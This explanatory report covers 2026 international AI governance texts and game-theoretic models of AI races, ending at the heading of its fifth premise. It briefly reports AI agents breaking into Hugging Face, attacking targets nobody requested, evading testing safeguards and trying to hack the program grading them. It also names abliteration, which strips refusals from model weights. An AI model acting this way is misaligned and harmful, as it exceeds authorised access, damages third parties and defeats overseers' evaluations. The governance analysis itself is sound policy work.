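# An international framework for responsible AI development: sharing information, aligning rules, reducing dual-use risks and distributing benefits

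## What an international AI framework would contain, and what exists today

An international framework for responsible AI development would have governments share information about advanced AI, bring their rules for it closer together, limit its dangerous uses and spread its benefits beyond the few countries that build it. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed versions of it, but in late 2026 only parts existed: a United Nations forum for discussion, a Council of Europe treaty that had not yet entered into force, a few technical and diplomatic bodies, and two political declarations that national leaders signed seven weeks apart, in September and November.

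### Regimes and what binds a state

Political scientists use the word "regime" for the rules, bodies and habits by which states govern a shared problem, whether or not they all fall under a single treaty. A "regime complex" is a patchwork of such arrangements in which none has authority over the others. The one for climate change includes a general treaty, a separate treaty on ozone-destroying gases, a scientific panel, a fund for poorer countries and various clubs of cities and banks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI would also get a regime complex, rather than the single world agency that some people were then proposing, and so far the prediction has been correct.

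The parts of a regime differ considerably in legal force. A treaty legally binds only the states that have consented to it, usually by ratifying it after signing. In many countries, parliament votes before the state ratifies. Until it ratifies, a state that has signed owes the other signatories little beyond a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024. R Street, a Washington think tank, noted at the time that the text still had to go to the Senate, and two years later the United States had not ratified it.

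A framework convention is as binding as any other treaty, but its parties agree on principles and institutions first and leave detailed duties to later protocols. The 1992 climate convention set no binding emission targets for individual countries, and the Kyoto Protocol added them for industrialised countries five years later. States join such a treaty more readily because they take on fewer duties at the start, but they may never agree on the protocols.

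A political declaration has no legal force, so a government that later ignores it breaks no law, though it may be embarrassed. Leaders can sign it on the day they publish it, without a vote in parliament. Companies can also sign a declaration, but they can't sign a treaty between states. This is an advantage for AI, since companies build most of the models in question.

Technical networks link the agencies that do the practical work, so that testing institutes in different countries can compare methods, and the members keep all their powers. An international organisation has members, a budget, a staff and usually a founding treaty, and its powers depend on its charter. The International Atomic Energy Agency can send inspectors into nuclear plants under agreements with the states concerned, while many other organisations can only advise. The first candidate for an international AI organisation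 is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to house in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

### The four commitments

Most proposals for an AI framework come down to some mixture of four commitments.

1. Sharing information: governments and developers would tell one another what new models can do and what has gone wrong with them. If an AI system under test in California broke into a hospital's computers in Lyon, the French authorities would learn of it through an agreed channel and not from the newspapers.
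2. Converging rules: states would make their requirements identical (harmonisation), accept one another's tests although the rules differ (mutual recognition), or at least arrange the rules so that one set of documents serves several of them (interoperability). A developer that had tested a model for a regulator in Tokyo would not have to start again in Brussels.
3. Reducing dual-use risks: many abilities of AI are dual-use, which means that they can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes, and states would agree on safeguards against the harmful ones. A model that helps a laboratory design vaccines may also help somebody make a virus more dangerous, so its developer might have to block certain requests or check who is asking.
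4. Distributing benefits: countries that do not lead in AI would get access to models, computing power, skills or income from the technology. A university in Nairobi might receive time on a foreign data centre that it could never afford to build.

The Carnegie Endowment arrived at nearly the same list when it sorted earlier proposals by function: scientific understanding, common standards, shared benefits and collective security. Collective security is broader than dual-use risk because it also covers how states might deliberately use AI against one another through their own armed forces.

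Most of the recent texts concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so rule-makers need a way to identify the models a rule covers. One way is to measure training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. Regulators can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but it is only a rough guide to capability. A capability evaluation is a more direct test of what the model can do, including whether it can help with an attack or act against instructions. A rule can attach extra duties to a given result, which then serves as a capability threshold.

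Anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or control their use, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

One existing part of such a framework, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, includes every member state of the United Nations. The General Assembly established it in 2025 by resolution 79/325, fulfilling a promise in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Its mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to facilitate open discussion. The mandate does not give the Dialogue power to make decisions.

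The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international meeting on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states with companies, civil society and researchers. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from the civil-society project CADE, puts attendance slightly lower, at 163 country delegations, among more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, a White House science adviser, talked about adoption and economic growth, while the European Union's speaker called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

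The session followed six months of consultations, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. This means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. So the states that would have to agree on a framework were, as a group, more interested in its benefits than the experts and activists were, and a text that covered only dangerous uses would probably attract few of them.

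The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They wrote it under their own names, and governments neither negotiated nor adopted it. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development but brings wide-ranging risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
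- Deep divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so approaches should be inclusive and interoperable.

No delegation is likely to object to any of these. Two of the four are largely about distributing benefits, the last touches on converging rules, and none mentions weapons, cyberattacks or incident reporting, although safe and secure AI was one of the session's themes. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (De Mooij, Center on International Cooperation, 2026) attributes this difficulty to the Dialogue's universality, arguing that including everybody gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator.

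The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs have a somewhat harder job because they should work towards "common understandings" on priority areas. New co-chairs have already taken over and were shaping a roadmap in November 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They can draw on reports from a UN scientific panel with a three-year mandate.

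### The Council of Europe Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention will be the first binding international treaty on AI once it enters into force. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, but not China.

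The European Union is the only signatory to have ratified the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It did so on 15 May 2026, during a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026, the convention's official record in the Dutch Treaty Database showed no other ratification and no date of entry into force for any signatory.

Under Article 30, the treaty can enter into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from Council of Europe members such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month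 following a three-month waiting period. Even if all four ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would bind nobody before 1 April 2027.

For frontier AI, the exemptions matter more than the delay. The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. (R Street's summary attaches that condition to defence, but the treaty attaches it only to national security.) The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A frontier model may well be at its most dangerous before public release, while its developer is training it or using it internally, and the treaty would seldom apply at that stage.

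The treaty's rules are looser for private companies than for public authorities. Each party must address the risks from companies' activities, either by applying the treaty's principles to the companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles. The European Union will do the same through its existing AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

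The Convention is still a reasonable treaty for its purpose. Its preamble is about discrimination, surveillance, censorship and the erosion of privacy, and its articles on remedies and complaints would be some help to a person whom a government's algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit. But it does little to meet the four commitments. Parties must exchange relevant information "as appropriate" and report on their own implementation within two years. They would share a set of general principles, a modest step towards converging rules. The Convention contains nothing specific on biological, chemical or cyber misuse, and on distributing AI's benefits it does little more than encourage parties to teach digital skills in their own countries. The preamble states that "further instruments" may supplement the Convention, so a later protocol on frontier models is legally possible. Because China took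 no part in the drafting, it could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every existing party agreed.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The political declarations of autumn 2026 addressed frontier AI much more directly. Leaders of 20 states and the president of the European Commission signed the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September, just before the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president are listed first, and the other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories said they were acting because capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

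The one-page text contains three requests, each to a different audience. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with independent evaluation and "mandatory" testing before deployment. The word "mandatory" is a little odd here, since companies cannot impose requirements on one another and the governments that could are the ones making the request. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification (checking whether parties keep their promises, without taking their word for it) and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

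That last item is the most ambitious idea in any text that leaders had signed by the end of 2026, but they agreed only to "explore" it. Still, the text includes all four commitments in some form, including distributing benefits, while the longer Paris text does not.

The United States, China, France, Britain, Japan and India did not sign. The United States made its position explicit two days later, when France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Narrower cooperation remained possible, as Washington had also reached a limited deal with Beijing on AI incidents.

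### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, which ended in the second declaration. The Élysée, the French presidency, titled it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government posted it on Government.nl a day later as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

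The declaration is political, so it creates no legal duties, whatever verbs it uses. Those verbs are still the best evidence of what the signatories were willing to promise in public. The table lists the main operative clauses in order.

| Who | Subject of the clause | Operative words | Commitment it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | "are committed to establishing" | Converging rules, dual-use risks |
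| All | Comparable test methods, through existing networks of institutes | "recognize the role" | Converging rules |
| All | Non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and a public repository | "agree to publish" | Sharing information |
| All | Compliance with the safety standards of national authorities | "commit to ensure" | Dual-use risks |
| Governments | Laws on responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | "recognize the need" | Converging rules, loosely |
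| Developers | Disclosure of a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | "commit to disclose" | Sharing information |
| Developers | Evaluation by independent experts | commit to "support", "where appropriate" | Dual-use risks |
| Developers | Mechanisms to shut a model down, also during training and internal use | "commit to implement" | Dual-use risks |
| Developers | Removal of safeguards, especially from open-weight models | "acknowledge the risk" | Dual-use risks |
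| All | A shared classification of incidents and timely reports of serious ones | "recognize the value" | Sharing information |
| All | A new mechanism for cooperation on incidents | "exploring whether" it would help | Sharing information |
| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | "commit to offer" | Sharing information |

Seven of the twelve clauses use firm verbs, and most of these cover things a signatory can do alone. A company can disclose a model's risks or build an off switch, and a government can protect whistleblowers by changing its own law. The clauses that would require signatories to act together, on classifying incidents or on cross-border harm, mostly use "recognize" and "explore". The exceptions are the common evaluation framework and the public repository, which are the two promises most worth watching. The text gives no date or responsible body.

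The section on information sharing opens by stating that all parties "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The next paragraph should give the details, but it mentions only the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of finding out whether a mechanism would help.

Some of the firm clauses also require less than their wording suggests. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised. Where an authority has done neither, the clause requires nothing. The shutdown clause is probably the most concrete in the document, and it covers training and internal use, which the Council of Europe treaty mostly does not. But it applies only to model operations within the developer's control. It therefore excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models, as well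 as abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The developers acknowledge that risk but promise nothing specific about it.

The Paris Call sets no capability thresholds and no level of risk at which all signatories would have to stop. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also notes the absence of shared risk limits. The text's only reference to checking compliance is the word "verification", which appears once, in a list of matters the participants considered urgent. The word does not appear in the Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

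The table has no row for distributing benefits, the commitment that governments had ranked first in the UN's consultations, because no clause covers it. The opening sentence expresses an interest in AI that is "widely available to all", and a later passage mentions making evaluation methods accessible to countries in different regions. The text does not mention money, computing power or training for people in poorer countries.

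The list of signatories changed within a day. The Canadian version lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. It also lists four civil-society and research bodies, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch version of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI without explanation. Only five of these nine states had also signed the Call for Control. Germany, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa had signed the September text but not this one, though the declaration remained open to new endorsements.

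Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone on evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers. But the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken part in the meeting, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The United States and China hold roughly 75 and 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues. The nine signatory states and all other countries together hold the remaining 10 per cent.

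OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the text even though the American government declined to, which makes up for some of this. But the compliance clause is weak for these companies. In the European Union they already have to obey the AI Act, whether or not they sign anything in Paris. In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, so the companies have few federal standards to comply with strictly.

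## The argument for a global regime, premise by premise

Governments promised one another little in 2026, and advocates of a global regime think they should promise a good deal more. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent treaty proposals and listed three reasons that researchers give for preferring international rules to national ones. AI's harms cross borders, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety, and checking compliance takes cooperation because the hardware supply chain is global. These reasons don't yet amount to a case for an agreement, since they leave open whether it would work and what it would cost. With the gaps filled, the argument runs as follows:

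1. Serious harms from AI cross borders.
2. Competition pushes developers and states to spend less on safety than they would jointly choose.
3. No state can fix this alone.
4. An agreement could change the incentives.
5. The gains from the agreement would exceed its costs.

States should make the agreement if all five premises are true, but if any one is false, they may be better off without it, however dangerous AI is.

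### Premise 1: serious harms cross borders

The clearest evidence concerns computer networks and germs. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The influenza epidemic that spread around the world in 1977–78 probably began with a virus from a research laboratory (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023).

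A sceptic can point out that the Hugging Face attack involved two American companies, hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and that the botnet is one executive's forecast. Plenty of AI harm also stays within one country. If a benefits office uses a biased algorithm, the victims live in that country and its courts can deal with the matter. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that countries should handle nationally whatever they can, and that the UN should concentrate on cross-border problems, such as monitoring AI incidents.

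This objection narrows the premise but doesn't refute it. In Amodei's account, the attack didn't depend on the target being American, and the same agents could have picked a server in Lyon. Cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and loss of control over AI systems are cross-border risks, while biased hiring software mostly isn't. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned the same meeting against fear-based stories about AI and thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful systems, including between a few countries and the rest. That is also a cross-border problem, although Delangue's remedy was more open-source AI.

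### Premise 2: competition reduces safety

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best when both are careful. If both race, neither gains any ground and both products are more dangerous.

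A has to guess what B will do. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. A's expected payoff is then 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing. Being careful is the better choice when 4p is greater than p + 2, or when p is above 2/3. If A thinks B is 60 per cent likely to be careful, the expected payoff is 2.4 from being careful and 2.6 from racing, so A races even though it would much rather that neither did.

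Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and mistrust alone can keep the players racing even though both would do better by taking care. A diplomat's job here is to reassure each side that the other will take care. Inspections, hotlines and published test results are useful if they raise each side's estimate of that chance from 60 per cent to 70. The deal then holds without penalties, because a player who leaves it reduces its own payoff from 4 to 3.

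If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing earns 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, while care still earns 4p. Care would be the better choice only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a player who is certain that the other will take care gets 5 by racing and only 4 by taking care. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players race and get 2. Reassurance doesn't help because neither is racing out of fear alone.

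A deal then has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for racing alone would do this, if cheats expect to be detected. Repeated play can also do it. If the two play every year, and B responds to one betrayal by racing ever after, A gains 1 in the year it cheats and loses 2 in each later year. A does at least as well by taking care as long as it values a payoff next year at no less than a third of the same payoff now.

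Which game describes AI depends partly on how dangerous the players think AI is. Suppose that winning alone is worth 6 and that a lone racer causes a disaster, worth 0, with probability r. The racer's expected payoff is 6(1 − r), which is 5 when r is one in six and 3 when r is one in two. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once r passes one in three. So a scientific panel that convinced two governments that racing was very risky could do more for a treaty than a year of negotiation. *Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar result in a 2026 model of companies. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop.

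### Conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, analysed a game of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), using letters instead of numbers. They derived five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. In the first game above, changing any of the four payoffs by a single point has the same effect.

| Condition | Meaning | Change in the first game | Confidence needed |
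|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to be careful | None; p itself rises | 2/3 |
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | 4 becomes 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | The lone careful player loses less | 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | The lone racer gains less | 3 becomes 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worse | 2 becomes 1 | 1/2 |

Ordinary institutions already change these payoffs. Liability for damage reduces what a company can gain by being careless, and customers who pay more for safe products offset part of the cost of being careful. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also profit from being first, avoid a race to the bottom on safety probably because regulators, courts and customers make them bear much of the cost of their failures. The researchers expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how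 safe a model is and many of the people harmed would not be customers.

A race to the bottom depends on an advantage in being first, but in many industries the companies that come later do better because they can copy the pioneer's research and avoid its mistakes. Askell and colleagues therefore described their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast.

### Race models

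In the two-player game a developer is either careful or not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let any number of teams choose how much safety to give up. Their model works like this:

- A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
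- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

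Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. In one case, none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and a win is worth se more to it than a rival's win, where s is the level of safety and e is enmity. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), with a ceiling of 1. More teams and more enmity reduce safety, and a larger role for skill increases it.

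If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader must cut its safety level to the gap divided by e, the point at which the runner-up no longer gains by cutting further. A leader who is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

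Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives the overall risk. The table shows the results of the formulas when μ is 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, the rows show that danger falls when teams are friendlier and rises when there are more of them. More surprisingly, the columns show that danger also rises as teams know more about capabilities. When capabilities are secret, a dangerous winner must be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak as well. When capabilities are public, the best two teams need only be close in capability for the winner to be dangerous. In some cases, though, public knowledge is safer. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5,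 the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with public knowledge and 78 per cent with private knowledge.

This result is awkward for a framework whose first commitment is to share information. But the information in the model is about how close each rival is to winning, so the result doesn't cover reports of accidents or of methods that make systems safer.

It also depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. In their version, luck affects the result, and a parameter m, the "decisiveness" of the race, sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. State 1's chance of winning is e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where k is a state's capability minus its safety and e is here the mathematical constant (about 2.72). A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning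 when m is 1 and a 99 per cent chance when m is 50.

States are tempted to cut corners only if doing so gives them a good chance of winning, so risk generally rises with m. Public knowledge now makes states relax if they discover a wide gap and race harder if they discover a narrow one. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, the harder racing outweighs the relaxation only when m is above 6, the value at which a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Below that, openness makes the race safer than secrecy. They also found that the race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser's tests can cause a disaster too. That seems the more realistic case for AI, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had won any race.

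Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Nobody could check this, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the Americans rushed a satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The researchers chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases help explain it but are weak evidence for it.

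Nobody has measured m for AI. If AI remains an ordinary industry, in which today's runner-up can lead next year, m is fairly low and openness should help. But AI systems have begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which is Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down. If that process lets a small lead grow by itself, the race becomes more decisive.

### Does competition change safety decisions now?

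Amodei's September essay called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker notes that none of the three helped to work out the details. Anthropic had earlier explained that it would not stop by itself because a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and little else, as quoted by Downes (2026) in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

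These calls are weaker evidence than they appear to be. In both versions of the two-player game, every player prefers mutual care to mutual racing, so every player would sign an appeal for everybody to slow down, even though in the prisoner's dilemma they would then race. The speakers also have interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to regulate the speed. A laboratory study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also supports the premise, although players in an idealised race may not behave like a company with thousands of employees.

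How companies act when they have something to lose is more informative, and some of this evidence goes against the premise. A company in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not choose to delay its own work, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. In September OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. In November Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted a trial rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

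Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains such steps by a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new hires to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which makes everyone else move faster too. The delay also may not have been a sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished training a set of models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would invite a whistleblower.

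None of this evidence shows how much a developer without rivals would spend on safety, which is the comparison needed to test the premise. It does rule out the bleakest version of the premise, that competition leaves no room for caution. Companies can withstand weeks of delay, but their leaders' statements suggest that they could not withstand years.

### Premise 3: no state can fix this alone

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining by itself postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would do more if the company kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation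 of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His description and the group's estimate can both be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

A national law would achieve more than a single company could. Amodei suggests requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects this to delay automated AI research by about two months and automated office work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. These figures are medians of very wide distributions.

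Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that many years are necessary. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. So even on Amodei's more optimistic view, the United States would use up its lead before it had the time it needed, unless it could also slow China down. If Lifland is right, the shortfall would be much larger.

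The objection is that most of the world's large-scale AI computing power is American, so an American law would bind most of the developers that matter. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, are in a position to slow AI down. Amodei's second essay is mostly about American legislation, with five elements:

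- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators inside the companies
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
- powers to pace the frontier

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

This is a good objection to half of the premise. An American law could probably settle the race among American companies, as drug regulation does among drug makers, but it could do much less about a race between states. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries trying to set strict rules may end up competing to offer the laxest ones.

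But even if no state can do it alone, it doesn't follow that all 193 must do it together. An agreement on the pace of frontier development primarily needs the United States and China, followed by any country where a developer might set up instead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, gives some support for this smaller group. In the model, a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile, doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The case for wide membership is stronger for incident reporting, because an attack can happen anywhere and the victims are useful members whether or not they build AI.

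### Premise 4: an agreement could change the incentives

An agreement works in the stag hunt by making each side more confident that the other will cooperate, and in the prisoner's dilemma by making it less attractive to race alone. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered them peaceful nuclear technology in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that starting late would have been futile for such countries because everyone could see how far behind they were. *The IAEA Solution* generalises the bargain in a model of technological competition. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, the leader shares other discoveries with it, and in some circumstances neither wants to break the pact, even without an outside enforcer. Under a similar agreement on AI, safety would depend on leaders sharing the benefits, so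 sharing them would not be charity.

Industry agreements have a mixed record. In the United States, the nuclear power industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members' plants, and most observers consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions. If that's right, voluntary promises like the Paris Call would need government backing to change much.

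An opponent can accept all this and still doubt that it transfers to AI. Training runs are easier to hide than reactors, which are large and stay in one place. In *Racing to Ruin*, poor monitoring is enough to make an agreement fail even when all the firms would like to stop, because each holds out in the hope that the others will quit first, which economists call a war of attrition. But closer monitoring might reveal how near the rivals are to each other, and that information was dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Rapid progress makes cooperation even harder. Repetition sustains cooperation only while there are further rounds to come, and Askell and colleagues warn that fast AI development would be more like a game played once.

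Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic has begun to do this on its own, and Amodei says that a White House accord has since called for similar steps across the industry. These evaluators could report that a developer is keeping its promises without revealing how good its next model is, and so raise trust without starting the race that full disclosure might. The arrangement is untested between rival states, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States letting the other's evaluators work inside its companies. For now, the premise is well supported in theory and among companies under one government. Between governments, it depends on whether they can find a form of checking that both sides would tolerate.

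### Premise 5: the gains would exceed the costs

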